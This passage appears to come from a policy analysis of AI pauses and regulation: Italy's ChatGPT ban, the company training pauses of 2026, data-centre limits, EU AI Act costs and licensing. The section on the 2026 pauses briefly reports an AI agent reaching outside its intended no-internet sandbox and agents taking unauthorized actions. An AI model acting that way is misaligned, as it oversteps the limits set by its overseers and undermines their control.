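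Some of the exempted work involved adapting the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs, so a halt defined by risk can easily catch protective research. In 2016 the NIH concluded that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan, a decision that critics still dispute. The project counts show that the pause affected a small field, but they don't show how much knowledge was lost or whether the pause prevented an accident. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. In May 2025 Trump ordered another pause.

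Europe's halt to approvals of genetically modified crops did much more damage to research, even though it did not ban any. From October 1998 a group of EU governments blocked new approvals, mainly because they wanted stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Companies then had little reason to develop crops they might never be allowed to sell. In 2003 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998, and that 61% of the private companies it surveyed had cancelled research projects on modified organisms in the previous four years.

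Consumer hostility would have caused some of this decline anyway, since European supermarkets were already removing modified ingredients from their own products. Lifting the halt in 2004 did not bring the industry back. In the following decade the EU approved only one new modified crop for farmers to grow, a potato for making starch, and a court annulled that approval in 2013. By then the German company BASF had moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. If an AI agency stopped approving releases for several years, developers might similarly cut back research that the law still allowed, and might not return when approvals resumed.

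### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there until late April. Economists used the block to compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had access. Their studies are the most direct evidence of what happens when a government suddenly takes away an AI product, but their findings on programmers conflict.

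Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software, but their release rate then recovered. However, only about 2.4% of these users made a release on a typical day, and broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

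Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time setting up these tools. That would fit the quick recovery, but they had no data on whether the programmers were the people using the tools.

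The two economists then replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it began. It found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active during the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky think that the ChatGPT of 2023 may have slowed beginners down with wrong answers they could not spot, although it may just have distracted them.

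In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and showed no significant change among more experienced programmers. Italians also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often, though the evidence for that is weaker.

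Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window, but that cannot fully explain it, because their own estimate for the first week alone is a fall of about 8%. The studies also differ in whom they call inexperienced, which countries they use for comparison and how they measure output. One measures how much code people contributed, while the other mainly measures whether they did anything on a given day. The newest users in *Beyond Code* had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The ban may have disrupted their work even after it ended, or something else may have been affecting Italian beginners. A small overall loss seems likely, but the effect on beginners remains uncertain.

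The harm to financial analysts was clearer. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened. According to an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, it widened most for companies with few institutional investors and little analyst coverage, where an AI tool would plausibly help most.

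The asset manager Mirova's summary of the working paper adds that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. That seems far too much to reflect only four weeks without ChatGPT. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing a whole month's profit should reduce its value by only about 0.4%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, or something else may have hurt the same companies, so the figure is better evidence of investor alarm than of lost production.

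A ban on using a model is also very different from a halt to training new ones. Italians lost a tool they already had, while a training halt would leave existing tools in place and delay better ones. A training halt would also restrict laboratories rather than users, and it would be harder to evade. A programmer can get around a website block in minutes with a VPN, but a laboratory would still need to obtain 100,000 chips. Italy's ban lasted four weeks, which is too short to show how research, investment or the location of companies would change. One country's ban on a foreign product also could not slow progress at the frontier.

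The Italian studies are more relevant to sudden shutdowns, such as the one the US government forced on Anthropic in June 2026. They suggest that users quickly look for substitutes and that the early losses are uneven. But when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, few people had used it for more than four months, and GitHub Copilot, a rival coding tool, kept working throughout. Businesses now give AI agents whole projects, so losing the best models for four weeks would probably do far more damage.

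### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses began after the July breach that targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

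The company said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. It also moved safety research to the new secure systems first, so the slowdown fell more heavily on other work. A legal halt could likewise let safety research resume first.

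OpenAI paused training again on September 20, after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached another company's chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI used its own AI agents to attack its training systems and found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training with no internet connection. This is unusually concrete evidence of safety work during a pause, though OpenAI could have done much of it without stopping training.

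During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, which would preserve some of what it had spent on Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the new safety requirements were slowing releases, but again did not estimate by how much.

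Over the summer, Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, after three incidents involving its agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The longer delay that Amodei announced on November 30, which did not follow an incident, moved the start of the next model's main training from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not ready.

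Amodei calls the six-week delay a substantial concession because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a fair way to measure what Anthropic risks losing to a rival, but Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only days. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago. If that is right, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

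Outsiders cannot easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. But the company probably did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not very worried about the delay. The rise doesn't show that they welcomed it, because a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

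Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to the July statement in which AI company employees asked for a way to slow development. The companies' own security failures are a simpler explanation for most of the pauses. By then, Anthropic had become less willing to promise a halt. In February it dropped a pledge to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, and Kaplan said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reported.

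The 1974 halt avoided this problem because it applied to every laboratory at once and had little effect on anyone's income. In 2026 each AI company decided alone when to stop, what to exempt and when it was safe to continue. No outside researcher has yet measured how much capability the companies lost by pausing or how much risk the pauses removed.

### Local limits on data centres

Local governments can slow AI without regulating models, by refusing to let companies build the data centres AI runs on. In the November 2026 elections, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Unlike the company pauses, these limits are compulsory, but each applies only within one town, county or state. Most of the opposition concerns electricity bills, water and noise rather than dangerous AI.

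It is too early to measure the effects of the November votes, but local opponents had already blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition. These totals overstate the loss of computing power, because a developer who loses in one county may build the same data centre in the next.

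Singapore's experience suggests that this happens across borders too. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using about 7% of the country's electricity, and reopened applications on a small scale in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, in neighbouring Malaysia, where capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by the end of 2024. Johor's cheaper land and power and rising global demand for AI also contributed to that growth.

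Local limits are also a blunt way to restrain frontier training. They apply equally to data centres that only run models for customers, and they don't stop existing data centres from training new models. If enough places adopted them, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive for everyone, and the largest AI companies could best afford it.

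## How AI rules affect small developers, new firms and poorer countries

Legislators usually try to spare small companies by setting a threshold, but the threshold only determines who has to answer to the regulator. The rules may still raise costs for a company below it because of the model it rents, the changes it makes to someone else's model, or what its software is used for.

### Who the laws cover

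The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, images or video counts as a general-purpose model, and its developer must document it, summarise its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and also requires testing, security measures and incident reporting. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) puts the lower threshold at roughly a one-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as in the earlier example, a developer would cross the lower threshold after spending about $100,000.

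California's SB 53 covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. Very few start-ups train models on that scale. New York's amended law closely follows California's, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an American advocacy group for start-ups. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires outside audits from 2028.

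A small company can also come under the EU rules by modifying a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the company becomes the legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, or $1.7 million at the same price, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

A company that modifies an AI model becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it doesn't know that figure, the limit is a third of the legal threshold instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Suppose a start-up adapts a systemic-risk model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It could use 10^26 operations on its changes before becoming a provider if it knew this, but only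 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth as many, if it didn't. Crossing the lower limit would bring all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Small developers therefore benefit when large ones publish their compute figures.

Most start-ups pay to use another company's model. Engine argues that rules on frontier models also affect these start-ups, presumably through higher prices, later releases or more refused requests. The rules would also give start-ups test results they could not afford to produce themselves.

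The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, so small firms are not exempt. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of AI rules, lists education, employment and critical infrastructure among the covered areas. A three-person company whose software ranks job applicants would have to assess risks, arrange human oversight and maintain a quality management system, much as IBM would. However, the Act gives small firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Most published cost estimates concern these rules.

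### What compliance would cost

The most widely quoted estimate is that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two partners produced this estimate for the European Commission by comparing about €29,000 of compliance work with a system costing €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, then forecast that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years (Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*).

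CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that this forecast seemed to apply the 17% to all spending on AI. The original study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and had applied the full 17% only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. Adjusting for the 10% share alone would cut the forecast to about €3 billion.

The two sides also disagreed about small firms. Mueller forecast a cost of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a completely new quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work, would cost €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff say they left this cost out because most AI companies already have such a system.

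Each side could be right about different companies. A medical device maker probably has a quality system, while a two-year-old software start-up probably doesn't. If the start-up spends €1 million developing its only product, a €330,000 system adds 33% to the cost. A company with 20 such products could spread the same expense across them, adding less than 2% to the cost of each.

The App Association (2025), an American trade group, has since quoted the 17% figure without its assumptions to argue against state laws that impose quite different duties. European industry groups quote other figures. COCIR's *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus*, from a group that includes makers of medical equipment, cites the Commission's analysis, which puts a small firm's costs at up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. It adds that other studies put the initial cost at €600,000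 once certification and staff are included. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology lobby, expects the Act to cost companies about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. Both groups want lighter rules and chose which figures to publicise, so the €600,000 and €3.3 billion are better treated as upper limits.

### Whether safety rules are a tax or a speed limit

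*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of American laws on frontier AI. Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar testing. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI laboratories told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than testing, and suggested a total of 1%. Future rules on audits and chip location might add another 1%. If American companies could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, these rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

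In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan objects that a company can't separate this work from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that, while accepting that it also prevents expensive mistakes. Alexander replied that Krishnan was counting delay twice, because the 1% estimate of the extra cost already included it. Krishnan was willing to accept 1–2% as an insider's estimate of that cost, but described friction as a limit on how fast a company can move.

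A review that adds little to a developer's costs can still delay its work considerably. Suppose a team makes 20 improvements in sequence, each taking ten days, and waits two days for a reviewer after each one. The reviewer might add 1% to the payroll, but the project takes 240 days instead of 200. Alexander's estimate suits the disclosure laws it was meant for, since they require most of the work only once per model. Krishnan's objection is much stronger against an agency that must approve training, internal use and release separately.

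The 1% figure also depends on an enormous training budget. William Fithian's estimate of the chips used for GPT-6 Astra implies a training cost of a little over $1 billion, at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Testing at $25 million would be about 2% of that, and if the hidden costs were again ten times as large, the total would exceed 20%. These percentages overstate the effect of a law, because companies also spend heavily on research outside the final run and the leading ones already do much of the testing voluntarily. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, which suggests that serious safety measures can cost far more than 1%.

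Alexander is more worried about laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would have required schools, hospitals and employers to assess their systems every year for "algorithmic discrimination". Alexander thinks such rules could deter small organisations from using AI or leave a market to one company with good lawyers.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured the effect of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because those duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed some to December 2, 2027 and others to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most researchers have instead studied whether companies changed their behaviour after the Commission proposed the law in April 2021.

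Patent data show no obvious harm from EU regulation. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, found that the EU's AI patent applications in 2021 were 98% above their 2016–20 average, compared with increases of 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world. But 2021 is the only year after the proposal in their AI data, and much of the research behind those applications must have begun earlier. They also compared the EU with a weighted mix of similar countries and found a small European advantage that could easily be chance.

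The paper also makes the broader claim that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between European and American spending on research and development. This is weak evidence about AI laws because it relies on a general index of product-market rules, which does not measure AI regulation. The shares the paper assigns to six causes also add up to more than 150%, because the causes overlap.

Tomić and Dragičević also looked for signs that AI inventions were leaving Europe. In 2022, European applicants filed about 98 AI patents on inventions made in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 on inventions made in Europe. The balance favoured Europe by 22 patents, down from 47 in 2018. A patent records where the inventor lives and who owns the invention, so it can't show whether a company moved because of a law.

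However, in records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups, the number of new companies in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021. The records run to 2023, so they include the American investment boom that followed ChatGPT, which may explain part of the difference.

In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined six years of device approvals, patents and venture funding in medical AI. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act was announced, except for a difference between EU and non-EU countries in one dataset. Medical devices already faced strict approval rules, so their makers may have had less to fear from the Act than other companies did.

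Investment totals are hard to interpret because a few deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that IT infrastructure accounts for 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% when only EU members are counted. In the EU data, investment does not rebound above its 2021 level. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which would have reduced investment even without any AI law.

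In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models from the EU, and Apple postponed several AI features there. Meta complained about data protection rules and Apple about EU competition rules for large platforms, so neither delay is evidence of the AI Act's effects.

American surveys mostly measure how worried business owners are. In a US Chamber of Commerce poll, 65% of small business owners were concerned about the cost of complying with differing state technology laws, up 14 percentage points from 2024, according to CIO Dive. Crenshaw, a Chamber official, says a third might scale back. The Chamber campaigns against these laws, and the poll does not show how many owners have scaled back.

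The EU's postponement gives companies time to prepare but penalises those that had already paid to comply. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, argues that postponing important parts of the Act would weaken the EU's ability to set standards that other countries follow. It also argues that the Act could make Europe less dependent on American suppliers, provided the EU also reformed its capital markets.

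Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under official supervision, may help small firms more than delay does. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission's proposed amendments included an EU-wide sandbox from 2028. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that financial start-ups admitted to a British sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than comparable firms. But a sandbox can admit only a limited number of companies, and officials choose them.

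### Whether licensing would protect large companies

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that limits on new competitors are among the favours they want most. Such limits can gain each existing company a lot while taking only a little from each customer. Suppose a licensing rule raised AI prices by $2 a year for 100 million people. Four companies sharing the extra $200 million would lobby Congress for the rule, but hardly any customers would lobby against it to save $2.

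Licensing could protect existing AI developers even if they never asked for it. They could sell their approved models while newcomers waited for approval, and officials would probably ask their experts to help write the tests. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) makes a similar complaint about state laws, pointing out that the largest companies have compliance departments far larger than entire start-ups.

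Supporters of licensing reply that training a frontier model already costs so much that the added cost of compliance hardly matters. The table compares Alexander's $25 million figure for testing with training costs from Belfield. The last two rows are forecasts for later generations of models.

| Training run | Cost of training | $25 million of testing as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $50,000 | 500 times the cost |
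| GPT-3 | $2.1 million | 12 times the cost |
| GPT-4 | $41 million | 61% |
| Next generation | $1 billion | 2.5% |
| Generation after that | $10 billion | 0.25% |

This reply is convincing about companies that want to build the world's strongest model, but not about those that want to match it a few years later. In the earlier example, a model that cost $1 billion to train cost $4.6 million to match three years later. Adding $25 million of tests would multiply the newcomer's costs by more than six. A licence required for any model with a dangerous capability, even one from a small developer, would therefore also protect incumbents most, unless the government paid for the tests.

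An incumbent's support for a rule does not prove regulatory capture, since the rule may also benefit the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture must define what the public interest requires, show that policy shifted from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also point out that a captured regulator may weaken its rules instead of keeping rivals out.

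Lobbying may have weakened California's SB 53, which OpenAI opposed and legislators narrowed. But the higher revenue threshold also spared medium-sized firms, which many people would consider in the public interest, and the timing alone doesn't show that lobbying caused the changes. Illinois's law looks more like a barrier to entry, because OpenAI endorsed it despite its compulsory audits. But it targets the most advanced models, so most of the expense should fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals.

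Interviews suggest that specialists worry more about weak rules than about barriers to entry. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts' main concern was that companies would end up with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. With only 17 interviews, the study is better evidence of which methods companies use than of how often those methods succeed.

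### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no company close to the frontier of AI, and University of Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to other large companies in the same few countries, and Epoch AI says the leading laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

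A global limit on training could narrow this inequality for new models but preserve it for existing ones. Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. A university with 1,000 H100 chips running at half speed would reach that limit in about 23 days, for roughly $1.7 million. A laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo could therefore train a model as large as any new one in California. But American and Chinese companies could keep using the stronger models they already had, and nobody else could lawfully catch up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar division between the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 and everyone else.

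A halt to chip production would be harsher, because a country that had few training chips when production stopped could not buy more. Under the hardwired pause, such a country could still buy chips to run foreign models, but would have to train its own at shared facilities. Plan A would be better for followers, because they could catch up to its common limit.

Writers in poorer regions disagree about how much regulation they want. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that imported Western systems hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. Latin American researchers who signed the Montevideo Declaration in 2023 wanted AI to serve the region's people and called for rules on risky uses. An Indian government committee led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran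 recommended in 2025 that India rely on existing laws for now and choose "innovation over restraint".

Birhane and the Montevideo signers want more control over what foreign companies bring in, while Ravindran's committee wants more freedom to build. All of them could reasonably object to a global limit their countries had no part in setting. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. But staying out of an agreement would not protect these countries, because they would also suffer from an AI catastrophe they did nothing to cause.

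For many local developers, rules on open-weight models matter more than a limit on training. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America that builds on Meta's open-weight Llama. A training limit with a high compute threshold would not affect such a project, but a ban on new open-weight models would leave it building on an increasingly outdated model.

Shared compute would help with cost. India's government has a pool of about 38,000 chips, which it rents to start-ups and researchers for less than a dollar per chip per hour. At that rate, the 23-day run would cost under $560,000. Inspectors could also check one shared facility more easily than hundreds of small clusters. But whoever runs the facility decides who may train a model and for what purpose, so applicants would need published criteria and a right of appeal.

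Exempting whole countries from a limit would be riskier, because developers from elsewhere could build their data centres there, just as Singapore's restrictions sent data centres to Johor. An exemption for small training runs would be harder to exploit at first, but better algorithms would gradually make those runs more dangerous. Access to a shared, inspected facility therefore seems a safer way to help poorer countries than an exemption.

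### Differing state laws

American start-ups complain more about having to follow many different rules than about any single strict one. Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026. Legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone, and at least a dozen became law. Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies, and Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI for certain purposes, such as providing emotional support.

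Counting laws overstates the burden if a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. Suppose it costs $10,000 to adapt a product to one state's rules. Adapting it for twelve states would cost $120,000 if each required separate work, but much less if meeting one state's rules also satisfied the other 11. Contradictory rules are worse, because no single product can satisfy them all. Keith reports an example from Matt Schruers, in which laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it.

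Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argue that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs comply with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. This argument is convincing for a company like Google, but less so for one with five employees. Their case for letting states experiment is stronger, because states can act quickly and adjust their rules as local concerns change.

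Colorado shows both the value and the limits of state experiments. Its 2024 law faced a federal lawsuit, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law based on notice and disclosure. Connecticut then adopted narrower rules, and Virginia ordered a study. A national law modeled on Colorado's original would probably have been much harder to undo. But Colorado dropped that law before it took effect, so other states learned about the political opposition but not how the law would have affected businesses or the people it was meant to protect.

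State AI bills can face opposition even when they target large developers. A 2026 bill in Utah would have applied only to developers using more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. The White House called it "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

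The FRONTIER Act would not solve the problem that differing state AI rules create for most start-ups. As introduced, it would override state laws only on disclosure, audits and incident reports, where the main state laws are already similar and exempt nearly all small developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would keep state rules for people who deploy or use AI and for the protection of minors. Those rules vary the most from state to state.

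A national standard for chatbots would help small firms. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest protections states have already established, which would preserve what the states have learned and give companies one main set of rules. But neither Butler nor the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia expects a comprehensive federal law within a year. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. The differences between states will therefore probably grow before they shrink.
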